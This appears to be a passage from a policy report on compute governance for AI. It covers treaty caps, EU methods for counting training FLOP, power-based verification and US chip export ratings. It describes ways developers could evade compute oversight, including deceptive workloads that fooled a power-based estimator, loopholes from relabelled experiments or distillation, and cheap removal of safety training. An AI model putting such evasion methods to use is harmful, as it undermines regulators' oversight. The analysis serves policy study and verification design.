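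Some proposals would allow development above the cap in one place. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a joint laboratory with the exclusive right to build models above 10^23 FLOP, and a multinational consortium with the same right above 10^24 FLOP. This would preserve some of the benefits of larger models, but the cap's effectiveness would then depend on how safely the laboratory operates and how well it protects the model weights from theft.

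### Keeping a cap useful as algorithms improve

Better algorithms weaken a fixed cap and the limit on unregistered chips, just as they weaken a reporting threshold. If compute requirements fall threefold a year, a single H100 could do the work of 16 after about two and a half years. Inspectors would then have to look for individual chips, and eventually for ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor ordinary computers and say it would be wrong to try.

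Nobody knows how far compute requirements could fall. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that a human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP while learning over a lifetime. If so, 10^24 FLOP is enough to produce human intelligence with the right method, and the brain is probably not the most efficient learner possible. A reader of MIRI's post on thresholds suggested that 10^20 FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. One H100 can perform that many operations in little more than a day, so inspectors could not enforce a cap at that level.

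Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel regularly lower the cap. The panel could use a broad set of tests and lower the cap whenever a model matched an earlier model's score with less computation. This keeps the cap up to date, but each reduction makes violations harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would be the first part of enforcement to fail.

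The agreement Scher and colleagues propose would ban or control research into more efficient ways to train general AI, training across scattered sites, and better AI chips and ways of making them. Governments would interview researchers, track their employment and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because frontier AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential.

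A lasting cap on compute would require governments to control algorithms too, which is the most burdensome part of the proposal and probably the hardest to enforce. Part of the case for governing compute was that algorithms are so hard to control. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of the field. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people with common hardware could pursue a new approach unnoticed. A single discovery can matter a great deal. The same paper cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

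A research ban could still slow progress without stopping it. Most researchers want legal jobs, funding and publications, and few would work in secret at the risk of prison. If the ban cut the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold, the 16-chip limit would take almost seven years to shrink to one chip. That would give governments much more time, but they would also lose useful research. Scher and colleagues would exempt work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, but many advances in general AI begin as ways to solve a particular problem.

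### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Much of the draft comes from arms control. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft, also drew on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Countries without nuclear weapons may run reactors if they accept inspections. Scher and colleagues would offer countries access to AI chips on similar terms.

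States have also agreed to numerical limits before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set limits below the great powers' existing fleets, so they had to scrap dozens of large warships. The naval treaty is a useful precedent for capping compute below today's frontier, although compute is harder to verify than battleships, which those powers could count.

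The precedents show that states can accept such rules, but Scher and colleagues caution that these precedents do not prove the rules would work for AI. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it. The treaty still did a lot of good, because nine nuclear powers are much less dangerous than forty. But if one superintelligence would be enough to kill everyone, an AI treaty with the same record would have failed completely.

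AI chips also differ from enriched uranium. They have many more uses, and a chip looks the same whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb, the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. Nuclear negotiators could sometimes limit a ban to what they were able to detect. The 1963 test ban, for example, left out underground tests because they were so hard to monitor from abroad. The MIRI draft instead sets its limit at 16 chips, below the level that inspectors can reliably check, on the grounds that anything looser would be unsafe.

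### Who would control the cap

The United States and China would be the only initial members of the agreement's Executive Council. They would appoint the head of the technical body, and either could veto its decisions. Together they could amend the treaty for every member, while other countries could only make recommendations. A country that left would have to give up or disable its registered chips and its equipment for making advanced ones. If a country that had left or never joined tried to build ASI, members could respond with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military strikes.

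For a country such as India or France, this would mean asking two foreign powers for permission to train a model that costs a few thousand dollars. Because the Council could order a surprise inspection of a suspicious site only by consensus, Washington or Beijing could block one on its own territory. The same rule appears to let either power block condemnation of its own attacks. The draft partly makes up for this by having each power verify the other independently, using its own intelligence services and all the technical body's data.

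Scher and colleagues reply that the present course concentrates power far more. They say that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, control could rest with one to ten people. They argue that other states could join the Council and that careful legal limits could restrain the inspectors. They also say that the United States and China have to lead, because the two countries do most frontier development and neither would trust an agreement it could not check for itself.

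The strength of this case depends almost entirely on how likely superintelligence is. If it is close, a clumsy agreement run by two governments may be better than a race between a few companies. If it is distant or impossible, the governments would gain permanent authority over an important technology to prevent something that was not going to happen. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction justifies the limits. But that figure comes from surveys and personal estimates, and nobody can test it the way engineers can test the failure rate of a reactor part.

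### Whether governments would agree

No state has accepted a cap on training compute, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for one did not exist when they wrote. A country acting alone would also gain little. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without the rest of the world might last a couple of years.

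They therefore describe six stages by which governments could approach a full agreement. The United States and China would begin with joint declarations and some information sharing, then set up secure lines of communication and notify each other of very large training runs. Negotiations over the ban and tests of inspection methods come in the third stage, and the treaty in the fourth. The last two stages are making superintelligence safe and then building it.

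Several developments in 2026 resemble the first two stages. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September, calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Later that month the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The dialogue creates a place where the two governments could discuss a cap. But slowing the frontier is a much smaller step than banning training runs at 10^24 FLOP, and within days President Trump had promised never to "stifle" AI, according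 to the Associated Press (2026).

Delay also makes the proposed cap less adequate. The draft restricts training but lets people run existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not clearly seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. A year later, Amodei wrote that AI systems were starting to contribute to their own improvement across the industry. If existing models can do much of the research needed to build better ones, a treaty would also have to control what people use them for. Scher and colleagues expect such controls to be more intrusive and perhaps impossible to verify.

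## How the compute used to train a model is counted

Legal thresholds and proposed caps depend on a training run having a definite size in FLOP. Developers normally estimate that size from the model's design and the amount of training data, or from the chips used and how long they ran. They also have to decide what to include, because a finished model depends on a good deal of computing besides the main run. Two honest developers could therefore give figures for the same model that differ by a factor of two or more.

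### Counting from the model's design

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, it makes a forward pass over some text, predicting each token from the ones before it. A backward pass then calculates how to adjust the parameters to reduce the error.

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains how many operations this takes. In the forward pass, each parameter typically multiplies one number and the chip adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter for each token. The backward pass takes about twice as many, because the chip has to calculate how the error depends on each layer's parameters and also on its inputs. The total is six:

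training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) applies this formula to several unnamed models. Model A has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) = 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The token count includes every repetition of the training text. Model G was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, which makes about 10 trillion training tokens.

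The formula suits a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, so the calculation should include only these active parameters. For example, the open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 397 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token. Using the larger number in the formula would overstate its training compute by a factor of about 23.

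The formula also omits some smaller operations. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts six operations per active parameter but leaves out the core of the attention mechanism, which compares tokens with one another and made up about 2% of the total for Beam. That share grows with the length of text a model processes at once, so the formula understates the compute for models that train on very long documents. The Commission tries to allow for this by recommending the formula only for "large" models, whose parameters far outnumber a twelfth of the tokens in their input. This test excludes almost no models, because one with a billion parameters would pass even if it processed a billion tokens at once.

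### Counting from the chips

The other method needs no knowledge of the model:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation

A developer can get the first two numbers from its own logs or cloud bills. The manufacturer's data sheet lists several peak speeds. The right one is the speed at the precision the developer used, not the higher speed for "sparse" calculations, which Epoch AI considers relevant only to inference. If the number of chips changed during the run, the developer calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results.

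The European Commission's Model H trained for 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s, which have a peak speed of 989 × 10^12 operations per second at 16-bit precision. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission calculates that training took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

Utilisation is the hardest part to estimate because chips often wait for data from memory or from other chips, and developers can't always divide the work evenly among them. Epoch AI suggests assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks. The rates it collected for large-scale training range from 25% for GPT-3 to 62% for GSPMD, software that Google used to train its language model LaMDA. Newer chips do not guarantee a higher rate. Beam's developers, using Nvidia B300s, reached 21% during steady training, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. Applying the suggested 30% to the whole run would have made their compute estimate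 two-thirds too high.

Utilisation can also vary widely between training stages, which a single percentage does not show. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on an open language model, gives average utilisation of about 21% for the main run, 8% for another stage and well below 10% for post-training, when the model often generates text one token at a time and chips sit idle until others finish. Post-training took 4,000 chip-hours and used 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 25 trillion operations per second per chip, about a fortieth of an H100's rated speed. The developers counted each stage separately and reported a total of 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP.

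### When the two methods disagree

The model-based formula gives a very different answer for the Commission's Model H. The model has about a billion parameters, so it would have needed 108 trillion training tokens to reach 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest amount the annex gives for any other model is 36 trillion. Training Model H on that many would take only 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of the Commission's figure. Perhaps the chips ran at about 16% utilisation rather than the assumed 50%, or perhaps the 370,000 hours included work other than training this model. The annex does not mention the discrepancy.

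A developer's hardware-based and model-based estimates can agree without confirming either one. The utilisation rate developers usually report is "model FLOPs utilisation" (MFU). *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) explains that software calculates MFU by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the operations each token should need, then dividing by the chips' peak speed. The operations per token come from the model's design, so putting MFU into the hardware-based formula just recovers the model-based estimate, including any mistake in it. A real cross-check needs a utilisation rate measured on the chips.

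*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a training run for which the software reported 26% utilisation, while a hardware measurement gave 34%. To save memory, the chips had discarded intermediate results from the forward pass and calculated them again during the backward pass. The software had not counted this recomputation, and including it raised the software's figure to 33%. With full recomputation, a chip makes two forward passes for each backward pass, which increases the operations from six to eight per parameter per token. The extra work adds nothing to what the model learns, so a regulator might reasonably prefer the figure that excludes it.

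Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, report a case in which the assumed utilisation rate mattered even more. Thomson Reuters made its Thomson-1.0-Large model by training Qwen3.5-397B further for three weeks. Using measured utilisation, Chen and colleagues estimate that this took 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 2.2 times the figure they would have got by assuming 30% throughout.

The higher figure may be too high, because Chen and colleagues measured utilisation while training their small model and applied it to the large one. Large models usually achieve lower rates because they have to move more data between chips. If both estimates used the same chip-hours and peak speed, the measured rate must have averaged about 66%, which is above Epoch AI's highest example for large-scale training, 62%. The true number for Thomson may well lie between the two estimates, but nobody outside the company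 can easily find out where.

### What counts as one operation

Multiplying a matrix of m rows and k columns by one of k rows and n columns produces m × n numbers. Each takes k multiplications and about k additions, so the total is about 2mkn operations. *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on speeding up reinforcement learning, counts this way. But chips usually perform a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single instruction, and some measuring software counts the pair as one operation.

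Chip manufacturers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations when they advertise a chip's speed, and Epoch AI does the same. A developer who counted them as one would report half as much compute, so a run of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP would appear to fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25. The factor of six in the Commission's formula for training compute is also based on counting two operations, although the annex never states this convention.

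The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute recommends counting every operation equally, whether it uses 8 bits or 16. The Forum, which represents large AI developers, reasons that a model's capabilities depend mainly on the number of operations. The Commission has the same rule. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training must therefore use the chip's 8-bit peak speed in the hardware-based formula. An H100 user who used the 16-bit speed with the same utilisation rate would report half the true amount. US export controls, by contrast, give more weight to operations with more bits when rating a chip.

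### Which work belongs to the model

Developers try out many designs before the main training run, generate training data with other models and keep improving the model afterwards. Whether the compute for all this is counted depends on what the count is for. The Frontier Model Forum wants to predict the finished model's capabilities, so it leaves out operations that did not shape that model. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want a count that developers can't easily manipulate, so they would include all the compute used on the project, with specific exemptions.

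Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider (the company responsible for a model) should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities when deciding whether the model poses systemic risk. For other purposes, such as deciding whether a model is general-purpose, the provider counts only compute that directly contributed to updating the model's parameters.

| Item | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues | European Commission, for systemic risk |
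|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation to save memory | Leave out | Count | Leave out |
| Discarded versions and experiments | Leave out | Count | Leave out if only people learned from them |
| Generating private synthetic data | No rule | Count | Count, including rejected samples |
| Training a distilled model's teacher | No rule | Count, unless the teacher was already openly available | Leave out |
| Safety tests | No rule | Leave out | Leave out |
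| Fine-tuning only for safety | No rule | Leave out | Count |
| Accuracy | Omissions below 5% allowed | Reasonable, documented estimates | Within 30% |

The Forum excludes discarded branches of a training run because nothing from them goes into the final model. The Commission similarly excludes exploratory research that helps only by teaching the staff something. Casper and colleagues object that developers need such experiments to build the model, and that excluding them invites abuse because a developer can relabel an inconvenient run as an experiment. But counting every experiment is also difficult, because one may improve five later models. Casper and colleagues admit that some ambiguity is inevitable. They would require an itemised report that gives a reason for each exemption and that auditors could check.

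A crash in the middle of a training run is another borderline case. If the developer restarts from a saved copy of the model, the chips repeat some of the work. The model-based formula leaves out the lost work, while the hardware-based formula includes it unless the developer subtracts those hours.

A developer may have a model write training examples, known as synthetic data, and keep only the best. The Commission counts the operations used to generate all of them, since the developer had to generate the bad examples to find the good ones. Generation can take far more operations than training. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If a developer generates 100 examples and keeps ten, it generates ten tokens for each one it trains on. If the generator is the same size as the model being trained, each token used in training requires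 20 operations per parameter for generation and six for training, so counting only the training would miss more than three-quarters of the total.

The Commission does not count the compute used to generate synthetic data that is publicly available, because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. This exception is sensible, but it lets a company lower its compute count by publishing its synthetic data before training on it.

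In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, software or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make good attempts more likely. Generating the attempts, called rollouts, also takes compute, but published figures often exclude it. *Planner-R1* (2025) calculates its total from a training program that reports utilisation only for parameter updates, so the total excludes both the rollouts and a separate pass through a reference model. If the reference model is the same size and the training uses every attempt once, the excluded work is four operations per parameter for each token, compared with six for the updates. The published total would then cover 60% of the compute. *ThunderSync* also excludes rollouts, and the teacher model's work in scoring them, from its main utilisation figure.

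Neither paper was written for a regulator, and these figures are suitable for comparing training methods. But a developer could mistakenly report the number from its software as training compute. The Commission's general rule seems to cover rollouts, because they contribute to the model's capabilities, but the annex does not mention them. The annex expressly excludes training reward models, which score the rollouts.

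In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, which learned partly from the stronger DeepSeek-R1. The widely quoted $6 million cost of V3 leaves out the compute used to train R1. Casper and colleagues think the most important loophole in the Forum's rules is that they leave out the teacher's compute. They praise the Commission's draft guidelines for counting it, but the final guidelines do not.

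Providers must still count the operations used to generate private training data with a teacher model, but these will usually be few compared with the operations used to train the teacher. Suppose the teacher has 100 billion active parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Generating a trillion tokens for the student model takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 2% of that amount. A developer could train several capable students this way and keep each below the EU's threshold.

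The Commission's choice can be defended. Including the teacher's full training compute in every student's total would count the same run many times, and a small student may be much weaker than its teacher. If a developer offers a teacher above the threshold in the EU, it will also have duties for that model. But students can still inherit dangerous abilities, and their compute totals would not show this.

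Casper and colleagues would not count the compute used to produce teacher models and other resources that were already freely available, because everyone has access to them. They suggest counting that compute if the developer itself released the resource within about six months before starting the project. Otherwise a company could publish a partly trained model, resume training it and count only the later training.

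In the Commission's view, a model begins with its large pre-training run, and everything the same provider does to it later, including fine-tuning, is part of the same model. A provider whose model starts below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP has to keep adding up the compute and notify the Commission if the total crosses it. This is closer to New York's rule than to Heim and Koessler's advice to count only the main run. If a developer has many variants of one model above a threshold, the Forum would let it report only the best one every six months.

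Casper and colleagues would exempt fine-tuning that only reduces risks, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, so that developers have no reason to do less of it. The Commission exempts safety tests but counts anything that updates the parameters. Safety fine-tuning is probably too small a share of most models' total compute to make much difference. Exempting it could also create a loophole, since companies tend to describe ordinary improvements as safety work.

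### The EU's margin of error

Providers may estimate training compute by any method, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. They must make the estimate before the large pre-training run starts. If it exceeds 10^25 FLOP, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, give the estimate to two significant figures and describe how they arrived at it.

A 30% margin is fairly strict for an estimate that depends on guessing utilisation, as the Thomson and Beam figures suggest, but it is generous near the threshold. Within that margin, a provider that estimates 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP could actually have used 10^25, and one that estimates 1.4 × 10^25 could have stayed just below the threshold. Between those two figures, even a provider estimating honestly can't tell whether its model is above the threshold, and one that wants to stay below it has some room to choose assumptions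 that lower its estimate. The Commission limits that room by asking providers to document their assumptions.

The Forum's 5% tolerance lets developers ignore small parts of the calculation, such as the embedding layer that turns tokens into numbers, but it does not limit the error in the whole estimate.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission will follow their interpretation when it enforces the Act, so a provider that counts compute differently takes a risk. The lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, above which the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose, is also only an indication. EngGPT2's developers classify their model as general-purpose even though, by their own count, its training compute is well below that threshold.

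### When another company modifies the model

Many companies start with someone else's model and train it further. Under the guidelines, such a company generally becomes the provider of a new model if its modification takes more than a third as much compute as the original training. The European Commission expects this to happen only in exceptional cases, according to its *General FAQ*.

The threshold is relative because training a bigger model on the same data takes more compute. For a given model, using a third of the original compute means training on roughly a third as many tokens. The new provider's duties cover only its modification, unless the original model posed systemic risk. In that case, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the new provider must assess and reduce those risks.

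A company that doesn't know the compute used to train the original model, and can't estimate it, instead uses a third of 10^25 FLOP if that model posed systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it did not. These fixed numbers will usually be lower than a third of the actual compute, so modifiers have a reason to find out how much the original developer used.

Thomson's estimated 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP would exceed a third of Qwen's training compute if Qwen had trained on fewer than about 13.5 trillion tokens, counting 17 billion active parameters. If Chen and colleagues had assumed 30% utilisation, that limit would have been about 6 trillion tokens. If Qwen's training set was between those sizes, the assumed utilisation rate would decide whether Thomson Reuters became the provider of a new model. If Thomson Reuters could not estimate Qwen's compute and Qwen did not pose systemic risk, the fixed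 threshold would apply, and Thomson would exceed it on either estimate of its own compute.

The Commission bases the one-third rule on the idea that a modification this large will significantly change the model's abilities or risks. Much smaller modifications can change the risks too. Removing the safety training from Llama 2 Chat took $200 of computing, which would fall far below the threshold.

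### Who checks the number

For now, hardly anyone but the developer counts the compute used to train a model. The European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026, and it can designate a model as posing systemic risk if the provider failed to notify the Commission as required. But these powers help only if officials find out that a reported figure is wrong or that a model was not reported.

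In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, an expert study for the Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) suggest several ways to detect false or missing reports of training compute. Officials could compare the results of the two estimation methods, protect whistleblowers and monitor large clusters for undeclared runs. Comparing the results would catch careless mistakes and crude lies. It would be less useful against a developer that supplied a consistent set of false numbers, particularly if the developer reported its utilisation rate as model FLOP utilisation (MFU) and calculated it from the same false model design.

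Outsiders rarely have enough information to estimate training compute themselves. Erben and colleagues found that, among companies with reasoning models, only DeepSeek had described its training methods or use of compute in any detail, so the researchers had to base much of their guidance on limited data and informal conversations with employees. Cloud bills can set an upper limit on the estimate, but only for developers that rent their chips. Counters built into the chips might eventually record operations directly, though none is ready for use.

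### Estimating FLOP without seeing the code

A 2026 experiment tested whether an inspector could estimate training compute from a machine's physical behaviour. It used two Nvidia V100s, an older chip that developers once used for frontier models, joined by a fast link. Without access to the training code, the inspector's software recorded the chips' power draw twice a second, how often their memory was active and how much data passed between them.

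The first version of the estimator took the total energy the chips had used and subtracted the energy they would use while idle, as well as estimates of the energy used for moving data and other overheads. The remainder was presumably the energy used for calculation, which was divided by the energy per operation to get the number of FLOP.

The experimenter ran small language models in 88 configurations, ten times each, and calculated the actual compute used from the sizes of the matrices. He or she then calibrated the estimator on two-thirds of the configurations and tested it on the rest, repeating this for 200 random splits. The median error was 15.1%. Using power alone reduced it to 12.9%, so the data on memory and communication had made the estimates worse. A small neural network that used all the measurements did best, at 10.4%. The result for power is encouraging for inspectors, because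 an electricity meter is much easier to install than equipment that reads the traffic between chips.

These errors are well within the Commission's 30% margin, but they come from tests in which no one tried to fool the estimator. The experimenter then designed workloads to deceive it, as a dishonest developer might. The most effective strategy raised the median error to about 25%. In the worst case the estimator missed 41% of the operations, so a run of 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP could be counted as 10^25. The same person designed both the estimator and the attacks, so a determined company with more time might hide more.

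The test also covered only the easiest kind of training. Every configuration used random tokens to imitate pre-training and kept both chips busy at least 80% of the time on average. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* points out that when memory speed limits a chip, its power draw and utilisation no longer rise and fall together in a simple way. Memory speed often limits reinforcement learning, which now accounts for a larger share of the training of leading models. The V100 also has no 8-bit mode for training, so the experiment could not show what happens when a developer uses lower precision to get more operations per unit of energy.

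Two chips are also far fewer than the tens of thousands in a frontier cluster. Averaging over that many might cancel out random errors, but it would not correct a bias that the developer deliberately built into the workload. If the worst-case error were the same in a large cluster, inspectors enforcing a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to investigate every run they estimated at more than about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, including many that were legal.

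## How different chips are rated on one scale

Officials who regulate chips don't have to measure the compute used in a training run. They need to know only what a chip can do, but they still have to decide which chips are powerful enough to control. Nvidia's graphics processors, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips differ in design, memory and number formats. US export controls rate them all by total processing performance (TPP), which measures only arithmetic speed. Since 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has repeatedly changed the tests it uses alongside TPP, largely because chipmakers kept designing products that fell just short of the limits.

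### Speed multiplied by bits

Engineers call a multiplication and the addition that follows it a multiply-accumulate. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined TPP in its October 2023 rule as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the highest number of multiply-accumulates, in trillions, that the chip could theoretically perform each second. The 2 in the formula is there because the industry usually counts a multiply-accumulate as two operations. An exporter can therefore multiply the speed on the data sheet, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits. An H100 performs 989.5 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. At 8 bits it performs 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 is also 15,832.

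The definition settles several points that chipmakers could otherwise interpret in their own favor. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers the chip multiplies, even if the chip keeps the running total in more bits. If a chip scores differently at different precisions, the highest score counts. A package with several processors gets the sum of their scores.

Only a chip's speed on dense calculations counts toward its TPP. Nvidia's chips can skip half the multiplications when two of every four numbers in a matrix are zero, so the company advertises almost 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100. Using that figure would double the chip's TPP. Qualcomm (2025), which also makes AI processors, says it usually quotes dense speeds because they represent the hardware's true performance.

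BIS introduced TPP because its 2022 formula, bits × TOPS, was ambiguous. Companies had told the agency that they could calculate TOPS (trillions of operations per second) in several ways. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, notes that a chip's rating can double depending on what counts as an operation.

Other export rules already traded speed against bit length. In 2022 BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that could perform 100 petaflops (10^17 operations per second) at 64 bits or 200 at 32 bits within 41,600 cubic feet, according to KPMG (2022). Multiplying speed by bit length gives 6.4 million TPP in both cases, the combined score of 404 H100s. But an H100 is relatively slow at 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists use for simulations and AI developers hardly need. It would take about 1,500 H100s to reach 100 petaflops at 64 bits, so the supercomputer definition is a poor guide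 to a cluster's capacity for training AI.

### Seven chips compared

The table applies the TPP formula to the makers' published specifications. Memory bandwidth is how much data a chip can move to or from its memory each second, and interconnect speed is how much it can exchange with other chips.

| Chip | Dense 16-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Interconnect (GB/s) |
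|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | 312 | 4,992 | 80 | 2,039 | 600 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 80 | 3,350 | 900 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 141 | 4,800 | 900 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 96 | 4,000 | 900 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 36,000 | 180 | 8,000 | 1,800 |
| Google Ironwood TPU | 2,307 | 36,912 | 192 | 7,380 | 1,200 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 800 | 12,800 | 128 | 3,200 | 784 |

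The interconnect speeds are the least comparable, because companies may count connections differently and link their chips in different arrangements. The word "chip" is also ambiguous, because the B200 and the 910C each contain two large pieces of silicon (dies) in one package. Per die, the B200 scores 18,000, only about 14% more than the H100.

The H200 and H100 have the same TPP, although the H200 has 76% more memory and 43% more memory bandwidth. The H20's TPP is only 15% of the H100's, but it has the same interconnect speed and faster memory. The H20 was built for China after two rounds of export rules had made arithmetic speed the main thing Nvidia had to reduce.

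### The 2022 rule and the slower links

The Bureau of Industry and Security's October 2022 rule applied only to chips with a speed score of at least 4,800 and an interconnect bandwidth of at least 600 GB/s. Considering both made sense because large training runs depend on both. The A100 met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and a bandwidth of exactly 600 GB/s.

The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, one on arithmetic speed and one on interconnect speed, so Nvidia could avoid it by changing either. It slowed the interconnect and kept the arithmetic speed. The A800 was an A100 with its interconnect cut to 400 GB/s. The H800 also had a 400 GB/s interconnect, down from 900 on the H100, but kept the H100's full TPP of 15,832, more than three times the limit.

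Slower links matter only when chips have to wait for one another's results, and good engineers can schedule much of the communication during other calculations. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and, according to its technical report, set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to handle communication. That left less capacity for calculation, but the loss was much smaller than the cut in interconnect speed might suggest.

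### Performance density and the H20

The October 2023 rule dropped the interconnect test. As Squire Patton Boggs (2023) explains, exceeding either of two other limits was now enough to bring a chip under control. One was TPP alone. The other combined a lower TPP with performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres:

performance density = TPP / applicable die area

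For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the limits were:

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement for exports to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which may then require a licence |
| 1,600 or more (but under 4,800) | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which may then require a licence |

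The density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match a restricted one, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq (2023). An H100 has a die of 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19.4. If Nvidia cut the same design down to a quarter of its size, each small chip would score just under 4,000, below the main speed limit, and four would match an H100. These chips would still fail the density test. At the same density, a chip would avoid the test only if it measured no more than about 82 square millimetres, and a buyer would need ten of them to replace an H100. Connecting ten chips costs more and wastes more time than connecting four.

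The die area used to calculate performance density includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the raised kind used in more advanced processes. A designer therefore can't reduce density by attaching cheap silicon from an older process. Using a larger advanced die for the same performance would reduce it, but would take up expensive factory capacity.

Nvidia accepted this cost with the H20. It uses a die as large as the H100's with most of the arithmetic capacity disabled, so its density is only about 2.9. A chip of that density would require notice to BIS at a TPP of 2,400, and the H20's TPP is 2,368. Nvidia also offered two smaller chips just under other limits. The L20 scored about 1,900 TPP with a density of 3.14, against a limit of 3.2, and the L2 scored 1,544 TPP, against a limit of 1,600.

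Nvidia did the same with gaming cards, which the rule did not restrict below 4,800 TPP. The RTX 4090 scored about 5,280, so Nvidia sold a version in China, the 4090 D, that scored about 4,710. About a year later it sold the 5090 D, which scored about 4,750.

BIS had expected some of this. Another law firm's summary on Mondaq (2023) warned of a "gray zone" of chips that stayed within the density limit but defeated the rule's purpose, and said they might face restrictions later. The H20, one such chip, was restricted by April 2025, when Nvidia disclosed that the government now required a licence for it and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two.

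### Why memory speed matters for running models

The H20's low score is a reasonable guide to its value for training, which depends heavily on arithmetic. About seven H20s do as many operations per second as one H100. Running a language model, however, also depends heavily on how fast the chip can read from memory, because the model writes one token at a time and the chip has to read all the model's active parameters for each one.

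A dense model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 GB, and a chip must read all of it from memory to generate each token for a single user. An H100 can read 3,350 GB a second, so it can generate at most 48 tokens a second for that user. An H20 can read 4,000 GB a second and generate up to 57. The arithmetic for each token is only about 140 billion operations, which would take the H100 less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

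The H20 loses this advantage when it serves many users at once, because a chip can read the parameters once and use them to write the next token for every user. In the same example, arithmetic becomes the H20's bottleneck at about 37 users, and the H100 overtakes it at about 44. With 300 users, the H100 is more than six times as fast. These figures exclude the memory taken up by the users' conversations. Reading a long prompt also depends mainly on arithmetic, because the chip can process many tokens together.

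The H20 is weaker than the H100 for some uses, but it is well suited to generating long answers for a small number of users at a time. Reasoning models often produce such answers. A regulator who wants to limit training can reasonably give the H20 a low score, but one who wants to limit the use of models also has to consider memory.

### The memory limit of January 2026

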